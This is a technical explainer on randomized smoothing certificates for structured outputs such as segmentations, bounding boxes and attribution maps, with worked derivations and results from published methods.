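# Randomized smoothing for structured outputs, and why its guarantees for attribution maps have been too loose

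## Smoothing a classifier, and what an attribution map is

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that a small change to the input of a machine-learning model cannot change its output by much. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and aggregates the results, for instance by majority vote. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which output a single label, and later extended it to models with a *structured output*. Such an output has many parts or a geometry of its own, such as a segmentation that labels every pixel of a street scene, a box around a pedestrian, or a restored photograph.

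An attribution map is also a structured output. It scores how much each feature of an input (each pixel, for an image) mattered to the model's prediction. A doctor might consult the map of a tumour classifier to see which region of a slide most influenced the diagnosis. Small changes to the slide can change the map substantially without changing the diagnosis, so a provable limit on how much the map can change would be useful. The first limits obtained by smoothing were correct but so loose that they ruled out almost no changes to the map, partly because of the mathematics of smoothing and partly because of the maps themselves.

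### Certificates

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that is within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x but gets a different output from the model. In the paper's example, a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice.

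Most defences against such inputs are empirical. The developer hardens the model, attacks it with the known methods and reports that they fail. This doesn't show that the model will withstand a new attack. In *Position*, a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a typical sequence, in which training on adversarial examples stopped the early single-step attacks, attackers moved to multi-step ones, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke distillation.

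A *certificate* is a proof, usually holding with a stated probability, that no input change up to a given size can change the output by more than a given amount. The largest size the proof covers is the *certified radius*. Unless stated otherwise, sizes here are in the l2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. An l2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value through its whole range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

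A certificate guarantees only stability. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input with probability 0.75, which would be certified everywhere but useless. They also point out that an already attacked image can carry a certificate for its wrong label. Similarly, an attribution map can be provably stable and still misleading.

### Smoothing step by step

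Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the form of the method that later work builds on. Start with any classifier f, the *base function*. Choose a *noise level* σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise that goes onto each input coordinate independently. The *smoothed function* g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

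$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, the noise vector typically has an l2 length of about 194, while the certified radius may well be below 1.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates them by sampling:

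1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw a large fresh batch (100,000) and count how often f returns the candidate. The batch has to be fresh because picking the winner and measuring its share on the same draws would flatter the winner.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability that is correct with confidence 99.9%.
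4. If p is above one half, return the label and a radius. Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The 99.9% refers only to the sampling. An unlucky batch makes the procedure return too large a radius in at most one run in a thousand. When the estimate of p is sound, the guarantee covers every change inside the radius, including those an attacker chooses with full knowledge of the model.

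This sampling takes a lot of compute. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares directly, gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 images from the ImageNet benchmark.

### The Gaussian shift bound

What turns a vote share into a radius is one fact about Gaussian noise. Let E be any fixed set of inputs, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x falls in E. Now move x by any vector δ of l2 length at most ε and add the same kind of noise to the new point. The probability of landing in E is still at least

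$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A matching upper bound has a plus sign in place of the minus. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, state both sides together.

To see why it holds, imagine an opponent who may choose E freely, provided that it has probability p under noise centred at x, and who wants the shifted noise to miss E as often as possible. At a point z, the ratio of the shifted density to the original one is

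$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ. The opponent does best by filling E with the points where this ratio is smallest, that is, the points furthest back against the shift, until their total probability reaches p. The result is a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (This is the argument of the Neyman-Pearson lemma in hypothesis testing.)

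The problem is now one-dimensional. The boundary of the half-space lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. The shift moves the centre of the noise at most ε/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so the probability remaining in the half-space is at least the expression above. Any other set of probability p would lose less under the same shift.

The radius follows at once. The smoothed label stays the same as long as its probability remains above one half, and Φ equals one half at zero, so the condition is Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ > 0. That gives

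$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Take p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. After a shift of 0.3, the label's probability is still at least 0.75. This lower bound falls to 0.5 at a shift of 0.64 and to 0.24 at a shift of 1.0. If the certifier also has an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up label, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which equals the simpler formula when p_B = 1 − p.

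Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier whose decision boundary is the edge of that half-space changes its label just beyond R. A larger radius therefore requires a higher p, a different σ or more knowledge about f.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all the noisy copies agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p stays below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 or 3.8σ with 100,000.

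The argument works for any set of inputs E, not only the set with a certain label. E can be the inputs for which a given pixel is among the ten highest-scored, or those for which the output falls inside a given ball, and this is how smoothing applies to outputs with many parts. The bound also holds for averages. If a function takes values between 0 and 1 and its mean over the noise is p, its mean after the shift satisfies the same inequality. This matters for attribution maps because averaging is the natural way to combine many vectors of scores.

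The proof does not extend to ratios. Khilji and colleagues consider a system that discards low-confidence noisy copies and counts votes among the rest. Suppose it discards 90% of the copies, and 90% of the rest agree on a label. The vote share is 0.9, but the probability that a copy is both kept and given this label is only 0.09, and the proof applies to that probability. In their one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1, putting the vote share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10.

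When Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) in 2019, they certified the correct label for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. No other certified defence worked on ImageNet at the time. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 71% at radius 0.5 by passing each noisy copy through an off-the-shelf diffusion model, which removes most of the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image.

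*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0 after training the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. These figures come from a sample of only 100 images. Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change give certificates with no sampling error, but their certified accuracy is much lower. The best ImageNet result in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is 22.4% at radius 1.0.

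### Three ways to compute an attribution map

S(x) is the raw score that a classifier gives to its predicted class for an input x. An attribution method turns x into a vector with one number per feature.

The simplest attribution map is the *input gradient*, the partial derivative of S with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score would change if that feature moved slightly. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) takes the absolute values of these derivatives and divides them by their sum, so that the values in a map add up to 1.

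*Integrated gradients* starts from a reference input x⁰, such as an average image. It computes the gradient at M evenly spaced points on the straight line from x⁰ to x, averages these gradients, and multiplies each entry of the average by the difference between x and x⁰ in that feature:

$$I(x) = (x-x^0)\odot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla S\!\left(x^0+\tfrac{k}{M}(x-x^0)\right),$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

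*SmoothGrad*, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the input gradient over noisy copies of x to make attribution maps less speckled and easier to read. It has the same construction as randomized smoothing, with the gradient as the base function and the mean in place of the majority vote. Since many people already used it, SmoothGrad was an obvious candidate for a certificate.

The input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad can disagree even on a model with one feature. Let S(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat, and take x = 2. The input gradient is 0, as though the feature did not matter. Integrated gradients with reference 0 gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full increase in the score between 0 and 2. SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gives about 0.16, the probability that a noisy copy of x lands on the slope. Each value is correct for what its method measures.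 *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that ground-truth attributions are often unavailable, so there is usually no correct map to compare with. Stability is one of the few properties that can be checked without a correct map.

### Measuring how far a map has moved

Stability needs a measure of similarity between two maps. Three are common:

- *Top-K overlap* is the number of features that are among the K highest-scored in both maps. Authors often report it as a fraction of K.
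- *Kendall's rank correlation* looks at every pair of features, counts the pairs that both maps put in the same order, subtracts the pairs that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order).
- *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two maps as vectors. The angle itself, used as a distance, is the *angular distance*.

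Suppose one attribution map gives four features the scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and another gives them (0.3, 0.5, 0, 0.2). The top-2 overlap is complete because the same two features lead in both maps, but the top-1 overlap is zero. Of the six pairs of features, four keep their order and two reverse it, so Kendall's correlation is 2/6, or about 0.33. The cosine similarity is 0.79, an angle of 38 degrees. Whether the map has changed a little or a lot depends on the measure, and a guarantee for one measure need not translate into one for another.

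Kiourti and colleagues repeat a complaint from earlier work that the ranking measures can penalise harmless changes. That seems right for images, where a high score that moves to the neighbouring pixel counts as a complete miss.

### An attack that leaves the label alone

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can easily change an attribution map. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the maps of x and x + δ as different as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed amount or altering the predicted label. The procedure resembles an ordinary adversarial attack. It takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the maps, and clips the result to the allowed range. It keeps the image whose map differs most from the original map, among those that still have the original label.

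One variant lowers the scores of the features that originally ranked highest. A second shifts the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels, this targeted variant moved a map's focus from a trailer truck to the cloud above it, but the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

They ran the two untargeted variants on 512 correctly classified ImageNet images, with input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Their baseline raised or lowered every pixel at random by 8 levels, without optimisation. Even then, for all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. (Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 2%.) The optimised attacks changed the maps far more, and integrated gradients was the most robust method.

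Small changes to the input can alter a gradient map substantially, in part because the map changes according to the curvature of the score, and tiny coordinated changes across very many pixels add up. The label can stay the same because the direction that most changes the map may be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction.

One limitation of this result is the size of the changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by eight levels produces a change with an l2 length of about 12, some nineteen times the radius of 0.64 in the worked example. An l2 certificate of ordinary size would not cover this attack at full strength, however tight it was.

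Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the maps for the original and perturbed inputs are both correct, since each shows the network's sensitivity at its own input, and that the fragility comes from the network. Kiourti and colleagues go further and argue that attribution methods should be compared only on inputs to which the model gives nearly the same class score. This is a reasonable objection to ranking attribution methods by their fragility, but a weaker objection to certificates, because anyone who relies on a map depends on both the network and the attribution method.

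### Valid, vacuous and useful bounds

A certificate for a map usually gives a lower bound on similarity. It guarantees that if the input changes by no more than the radius, the new map will have at least a certain cosine similarity, or a certain overlap, with the old one. Suppose the lowest cosine similarity that any change within the radius can produce is 0.8.

- "At least 0.75" is *valid*, because it holds for every allowed change. "At least 0.9" is not.
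- "At least −1" is valid but *vacuous*: it excludes nothing, since no two vectors have a lower cosine.
- "At least 0.7" is valid and *useful* to someone who needs to know that the map cannot turn by more than about 46 degrees.

The value at which a bound becomes vacuous depends on the measure and on the maps. If all scores are absolute values, no cosine can fall below 0, so a lower bound of 0 excludes nothing. With four features and K = 3, any two sets of top features share at least two members, so a guaranteed overlap of two also excludes nothing. A bound can be very weak without being vacuous. A guaranteed cosine of −0.98 excludes only maps that have turned by more than 168 degrees, so a map could still point almost exactly the opposite way.

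## Certifying each part of an output separately

The most direct way to extend smoothing beyond class labels is to treat a structured output as many small outputs and certify each one. A segmentation becomes one label per pixel, and a bounding box becomes four numbers and a label. This takes no extra runs of the model, because each run on a noisy copy of the input produces all the parts. The Gaussian shift bound applies unchanged to the labels, but the numbers need a different way of aggregating the noisy outputs.

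### Medians for numbers

Suppose a detector returns the position of a box's left edge in an image 640 pixels wide. The shift bound covers averages of values between 0 and 1, so it can be applied to the average position over noisy copies after dividing by 640. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Detection as Regression* that the resulting guarantee is weak. With their noise level of σ = 0.25 and input changes of size up to ε = 0.36, ε/σ is 1.44, and an average position of 320 is only guaranteed to stay between 48 and 592. The range would be just as wide if every noisy copy had given exactly 320, because the bound uses only the average and the ends of the scale. For an output without limits, the bound gives no guarantee.

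*Median smoothing* returns the median of the noisy outputs instead. Write q_p(x) for the value that a fraction p of the outputs on noisy copies of x do not exceed. After any input change δ of length at most ε, the median satisfies

$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\mathrm{median}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x).$$

The new median lies between about the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs when ε equals σ, and between about the 2nd and 98th when ε is 2σ.

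The proof applies the shift bound to the set E of inputs for which the detector returns at most u, where u is the upper limit q_{Φ(ε/σ)}(x). A noisy copy of x lands in E with probability at least Φ(ε/σ). After the shift, that probability is still at least Φ(ε/σ − ε/σ) = Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the outputs at the new point are therefore at most u, so their median is also at most u. The lower limit follows in the same way.

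The width of this guarantee depends on how well the noisy outputs agree. If the left edge is normally distributed around 320 with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the median can move by at most 7.2 pixels, compared with 272 under the bound on the average. But if the detector picks a different object in 40% of the noisy copies, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles, which set the bound, belong to different objects, and the bound is about as wide as the distance between those objects.

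The true percentiles are unknown, so the certifier sorts the sampled outputs and chooses a value above the sample percentile for the upper bound and below it for the lower bound. Chiang and colleagues use 2,000 noisy copies and a confidence of 99.999%. For an upper bound on the 92.5th percentile, this means taking roughly the 1,900th smallest value rather than the 1,850th.

### From percentiles to a bounding box

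Median smoothing gives each of the four edges of a box a lower and an upper limit. The label is a fifth coordinate, which is certified only if its two limits coincide. Chiang and colleagues judge a box by its *intersection over union* with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The worst box within the limits has every edge at one of its two extremes, so checking 16 combinations is enough (unless opposite edges could cross, in which case the worst value is zero). The detection is certifiably correct if the worst combination scores above 0.5. For a perfectly placed box of 100 by 100 pixels whose edges can each move by 10 pixels, the worst value is 0.64. If the edges can move by 15 pixels, it is 0.49, and the detection cannot be certified.

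Detectors also return lists of varying length in no fixed order. The third box may be a dog in one noisy copy and a car in the next, so the median of the third boxes is meaningless. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and by location in the image, sort each group by location, and fill the empty places with a dummy value. They also put a denoiser in front of the detector.

The test used 5,000 images from the COCO benchmark and the detector YOLOv3. Average precision, a standard score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 48.7% for the original detector to 32.0% for the smoothed one. The *certified* average precision, a lower bound that holds for any change to the image of size up to 0.36, was 4.2% with the denoiser and 0.4% without it.

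Chiang and colleagues suspect that the true robustness is much better than 4.2%, because an attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall by only 1.1%. That attack estimated its direction from just five noisy copies per step, so a stronger one might do more damage. Still, some of the looseness comes from constructing the worst box by combining the worst position of each edge, even though a single change to the image may not be able to produce all four.

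Taking the median of each edge separately can also produce a box that the detector never returned. If three noisy copies give boxes that run horizontally from 0 to 10, from 2 to 4 and from 5 to 6, the median edges are 2 and 6. Center smoothing, covered in the next section, treats the box as one object.

### Segmentation with abstention

In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain why the two obvious ways to certify a segmentation fail. The first treats the whole segmentation as a single label, so the segmentations of two noisy copies of an image agree only if they match on every pixel, which almost never happens. The second certifies every pixel and takes the smallest radius, so a single pixel whose label flips with the noise, such as one on the outline of a pedestrian, leaves the whole image without a certificate.

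Their algorithm, SegCertify, gives up on such pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half, and the smoothed function labels a pixel only if one label has a probability above τ there. Elsewhere it abstains. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a few noisy copies (10 in the image experiments) and note the most frequent label at each pixel.
2. Run it on a larger fresh batch (100 or 500) and count how often that label comes back.
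3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only τ.
4. Keep the labels whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of pixels, and abstain on the rest.
5. Return the labels together with one radius for all of them, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95. A higher threshold certifies fewer pixels, but against larger changes.

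The guarantee is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, which states that the thresholded output at every labelled pixel stays the same for any change within the radius. The argument proves only that the label's probability stays above one half, so no other label can replace it. The probability can still fall below τ, so an attacker may be able to make the algorithm abstain at a pixel with a certified label. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, a label's probability may drop from 0.76 to 0.62 after a change of size 0.1.

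### Two million tests at once

Cityscapes, one of the two image collections in these experiments, contains street scenes of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million pixels per image. If each pixel's test had a 0.001 chance of wrongly approving a label, an image could contain about 2,100 wrong approvals on average. Fischer and colleagues want the chance of any wrong approval in an image to be at most 0.001.

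The *Bonferroni correction* achieves this by dividing the permitted error by the number of tests, so a p-value has to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pixels can still meet this threshold because p-values shrink exponentially with the number of copies. With τ = 0.75 and 100 copies, a pixel tested on its own would need 89 matching labels to pass, and with the correction it needs 98. With τ = 0.95, 100 copies are too few even for a single test. With 500 copies, the corrected test requires 499 matches.

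*Holm's correction* can approve a few more pixels with the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, the second with α/(N − 1) and so on, where α is the permitted error and N is the number of pixels. It approves pixels in this order until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose the procedure should abstain on M of the pixels. When it first wrongly approves one of them, it has approved at most N − M others, so the limit at that point is at most α/M. The chance that any of the M pixels' p-values falls below α/M is at most α. Neither correction requires the tests to be independent, which is essential here because all the pixels share the same noisy copies.

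The choice between them made little difference in practice. Most pixels were far from the threshold, and the Bonferroni correction raised the Cityscapes abstention rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, except in one setting where it added 1.7.

The table gives some of Fischer and colleagues' results, each from 100 images. Pascal Context is a collection of everyday photographs with 59 classes. "Scale" is the size at which the network processes the noisy image.

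| Images | Scale | σ | Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% |
| Cityscapes | full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% |
| Cityscapes | half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% |
| Cityscapes | quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% |
| Pascal Context | full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 55% | 22% |
| Pascal Context | quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 10% | 61% |

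An ordinary network, which gives no guarantee, correctly labels 97% of Cityscapes pixels and 77% of Pascal Context pixels at full scale. Shrinking the image helps at high noise because it averages out much of the noise. The method also certified the correct part label for 78% of points in three-dimensional point clouds and abstained on 16%.

The accuracy on Cityscapes is impressive, but the radii are small for images of this size. Raising every colour value by one level out of 255 moves the image a distance of 9.8, twelve times the largest radius in the table.

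### One attacker, many certificates

SegCertify tests each pixel against the input change that is worst for that pixel. In the shift bound, the worst set is a half-space facing a particular direction, and this direction may be quite different for two pixels. However, the attacker has to choose one changed image for all the pixels.

Suppose two outputs depend on separate halves of an image, and each has a certified radius of 0.5. The separate certificates guarantee neither output against a change of total size 0.6. But an attacker would have to change each half by at least 0.5 to alter both outputs, for a total of at least √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so a change of 0.6 leaves at least one output the same. A *collective certificate* is a lower bound on the number of outputs that stay the same under any single change of a given size.

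In *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023, first presented in 2021), Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues developed such certificates for networks that label the nodes of a graph. In their main experiments, the graph links papers by citation, each paper's label depends only on papers at most two links away, and the attacker may delete a limited number of features anywhere in the graph. For each node, the ordinary smoothing certificate gives the smallest number of deletions that might change its label. To compute the collective certificate, they distribute the attacker's deletions so that as many nodes as possible have at least that number within two links. All the other nodes keep their labels. Solving this problem exactly is slow on large graphs, so they also allow fractional deletions, which turns it into a linear program. The bound remains valid because fractional deletions only give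 the attacker more options.

On the Citeseer graph, with 2,110 nodes, the average certifiable number of deletions rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average is taken over attack budgets, weighted by the share of nodes that remain certified at each budget. It is high because even several hundred deletions cannot be in every neighbourhood at once, and it doesn't mean that a typical node withstands 351 deletions near it. The advantage disappears if every output depends on the whole input, or if the attacker can add links freely, since any two nodes may then become neighbours.

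### Localized smoothing

In most segmentation networks, every label depends on the whole image in principle, though mainly on what is nearby. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, exploit this softer kind of locality. They divide the image into a grid and smooth the labels of each cell with a different noise distribution, weak near the cell and strong far away. If σ_d is the noise level at input coordinate d, a label with probability p above one half is safe as long as

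$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2.$$

If the noise is equal everywhere, the certified region for a label is the usual ball of radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions where the noise is strongest. A change in the top left corner uses up the attacker's budget but has little effect on the labels at the bottom right. As with the graphs, a linear program finds the allocation of the budget that could change the most labels.

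The joint calculation helps only if the noise is unequal. If every certificate is a ball around x, a change longer than several of the radii lies outside all of those balls, whatever its direction, so the joint calculation gives the same count as the separate certificates.

On the Pascal VOC photographs, with a grid of 3 by 5 cells, the separate certificates from localized noise covered changes no larger than 0.45, and the linear program extended this to 1.15. But each of the 15 cells needs its own batch of noisy images, and SegCertify, given the same total number, had a better combination of accuracy and robustness over most of the range. On Cityscapes, localized smoothing did better only for models too inaccurate to be useful. On Citeseer, with the same total number of samples, it sometimes improved accuracy by more than 7 percentage points while also certifying more deletions. Separate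 certificates are therefore wasteful, but how much of the waste can be recovered depends on the model, and the gain for image segmentation has so far been small.

### Coarser labels and sparser noise

Abstention also wastes information when labels are closely related. A pixel may fail the test because the network labels it "car" in some noisy copies and "truck" in others, even though it labels the pixel as some kind of vehicle in all of them. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the broader label in such cases. Its algorithm first uses a small batch of noisy copies to compare the network's average confidence in the two leading labels at each pixel. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then counts the coarse labels in a fresh batch and proceeds as SegCertify does.

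Labelling every pixel "everything" would bring the abstention rate to zero without giving any information, so Anani and colleagues score each correct certified label by how much it narrows down the possibilities. The exact class scores 1, "everything" would score 0, and a group of six out of 19 classes scores 0.39. On COCO-Stuff, with 171 classes, at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.34, the hierarchy reduced abstention from 45% to 32% and raised the average score from 0.31 to 0.35. On Cityscapes, abstention fell from 26% to 15% and the score rose from 0.41 to 0.44. The gains in information are modest, though a driving system may only need to know that an area is not road.

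*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) has a similar name but a different purpose. It is designed for attackers who can change only a few pixels or graph nodes, but by a large amount. The method selects each pixel with some probability and adds noise only to the selected ones, so most of the image stays clean if the probability is low. The smoothing argument helps only when all the changed pixels are selected. With a selection probability of 0.9 and two changed pixels, this happens in 81% of the draws, and the certificate has to allow for the worst case in the remaining 19%. The certificate covers a single label, and Scholten and colleagues suggest treating a model with many outputs as many independent classifiers.

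### Language models

Text is hard to certify part by part because changing an early word can change everything after it. Treating each complete answer as a class doesn't work either, since noisy copies of the input rarely produce identical answers. Recent work on language models mostly certifies a label attached to the text.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, study models that answer questions about an image. They add noise to the image but not the question, and a second language model classifies each answer by whether it is harmful, which robot command it expresses, or whether it means the same as an earlier answer. The certificate covers this class, but the wording of the answer can still change.

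Seferis and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't matter as long as it is wrong less than half the time. If the judge gives a verdict with probability q and has error rate e, they calculate the true probability as (q − e)/(1 − 2e), which is at least q whenever q is above one half. The formula assumes that the judge has the same error rate on harmless and harmful answers. Suppose that 80% of the answers are harmless, and that the judge passes all of these and half of the harmful ones. Then q is 0.9 and the overall error rate is 0.1, so the formula gives 1.0, although the true figure is 0.8. Without the assumption of equal error rates, the certificate still holds for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are harmless.

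*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method for certifying against changes to the prompt itself. The method deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes the shortened prompts to a detector. It can certify against very long suffixes added by an attacker, but the guarantee is only about as good as the detector's accuracy on the original text. This method too certifies a label. Another 2023 defence, which perturbs individual characters, does not certify particular prompts.

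Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use a language model as a classifier, for instance of the sentiment of a news item, and certify its label against the substitution of up to d words. Their noise keeps a random s of the n words and replaces the others with synonyms. The basis of the bound is the probability that at least one of the changed words is among those kept,

$$\Delta = 1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

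If the input has 20 words and the noise keeps 4 of them, Δ is 0.20 when one word is changed and 0.37 when two are. Each label's probability can change by at most Δ times a factor between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the synonyms preserve the meaning.

To obtain larger radii, CluCERT groups the noisy sentences by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. This is questionable for the same reason as counting votes after discarding low-confidence copies. The bound applies to a label's probability over all noisy sentences, not to its share of the votes within a selected group.

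## Certifying the output as a whole: center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies how similar the whole output will stay, which certificates for single pixels or box edges do not directly provide. The method treats every possible output as a point in a space with a distance d, such as one minus the intersection over union for two boxes. Given an input x and a size ε, it computes a *certified distance*. With high probability, no change to x of length up to ε can move the smoothed output further than that.

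The same procedure works for boxes, images and vectors of scores, and the outputs do not have to be bounded. The proof only requires the distance to be the same in both directions and to satisfy the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly.

### The smallest ball that holds half the outputs

Running the model on many noisy copies of x produces a cloud of outputs. The smoothed function returns the center of the smallest ball that holds at least half of this cloud. In symbols, it returns the point z that allows the smallest radius r in

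$$P\big(d(f(x+\eta),z)\le r\big)\ge\tfrac12, \qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

For single numbers, a ball is an interval. If five noisy copies give 10, 11, 12, 50 and 90, the shortest interval holding at least half of them runs from 10 to 12, and its center is 11. The mean of all five is 34.6. Replacing the 90 with 9,000 would raise the mean to 1,816.6 but leave the center at 11.

The guarantee depends on a second, larger ball around the same center. Its radius R is large enough that the ball still holds more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed change to the input. Now suppose an attacker moves x to x′.

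1. The ball of radius R around the old center holds more than half of the noisy outputs at x′, by the choice of R.
2. The smoothed function at x′ looks for the smallest ball holding at least half of those same outputs. The ball in step 1 is one candidate, so the smallest one has a radius of at most R.
3. One ball holds more than half of the outputs and the other at least half. Together that is more than the whole, so the balls must have a point y in common.
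4. The old center is within R of y, and so is the new center. By the triangle inequality, the two centers are at most 2R apart.

The Gaussian shift bound determines R. If the ball holds more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy outputs at x, it must hold more than half of the noisy outputs at x′. When ε equals σ, this share is about 84%, so R is roughly the 84th percentile of the distances from the center to the outputs at x.

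### Reading the radius off a sample

In practice the certifier has only a finite sample, and finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally intractable for some distances. Kumar and Goldstein use an approximation that works for all of them:

1. Run the base function on n noisy copies (10,000 in most of their experiments) and choose, from these outputs, the one with the smallest median distance to the others. This is the center.
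2. Draw n fresh copies and check that the ball around the center holds about half of their outputs. If it holds too few, abstain.
3. Draw a third batch of m copies (usually a million) and compute the distance of each output from the center.
4. Sort these distances, take the one at quantile q as R̂, the estimate of R, and return 3R̂ as the certified distance.

The algorithm takes the center from the sampled outputs, so it always returns an output the model produced, unlike median smoothing applied to each edge of a box.

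The sampled ball may hold slightly less than half of the true distribution, so the proof needs some slack, Δ. The ball at x′ only has to hold 1/2 − Δ of the outputs, and in exchange the ball around the old center has to hold more than 1/2 + Δ, so that the two still meet. This raises the quantile to

$$q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\Delta\right)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

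where the last term corrects for sampling error and α is the permitted chance of failure at this stage, 0.005 in the experiments. The usual value of Δ is 0.05. The table shows what follows for the three ratios of ε to σ that Kumar and Goldstein tried.

| ε/σ | Percentile before the sampling correction | With 10,000 copies | With 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| 1.5 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.0 |
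| 2 | 98.3 | 99.95 | 98.5 |

At a ratio of 2 with 10,000 copies, R̂ is about the fifth-largest distance in the sample. At a ratio slightly above 2.01, q would exceed 1 and the procedure would fail. With a million copies, the ratio can be as high as about 2.8.

Each certificate holds with 99% probability, but only for one changed input at a time, because the smoothed function draws new noise for every input. An attacker who can submit a thousand inputs has a thousand chances to get a draw that violates the certificate.

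### Factors of 2, 3 and 10

The proof gives a bound of 2R, but the algorithm returns 3R̂ because it chooses the center from among the samples. Two outputs inside a ball of radius r can be up to 2r apart, so a ball centered on one of them may need a radius of 2r to cover the rest. At x′, the new center may therefore be 2R̂ from the meeting point instead of R̂. Adding the distance of R̂ from the meeting point to the old center gives 3R̂.

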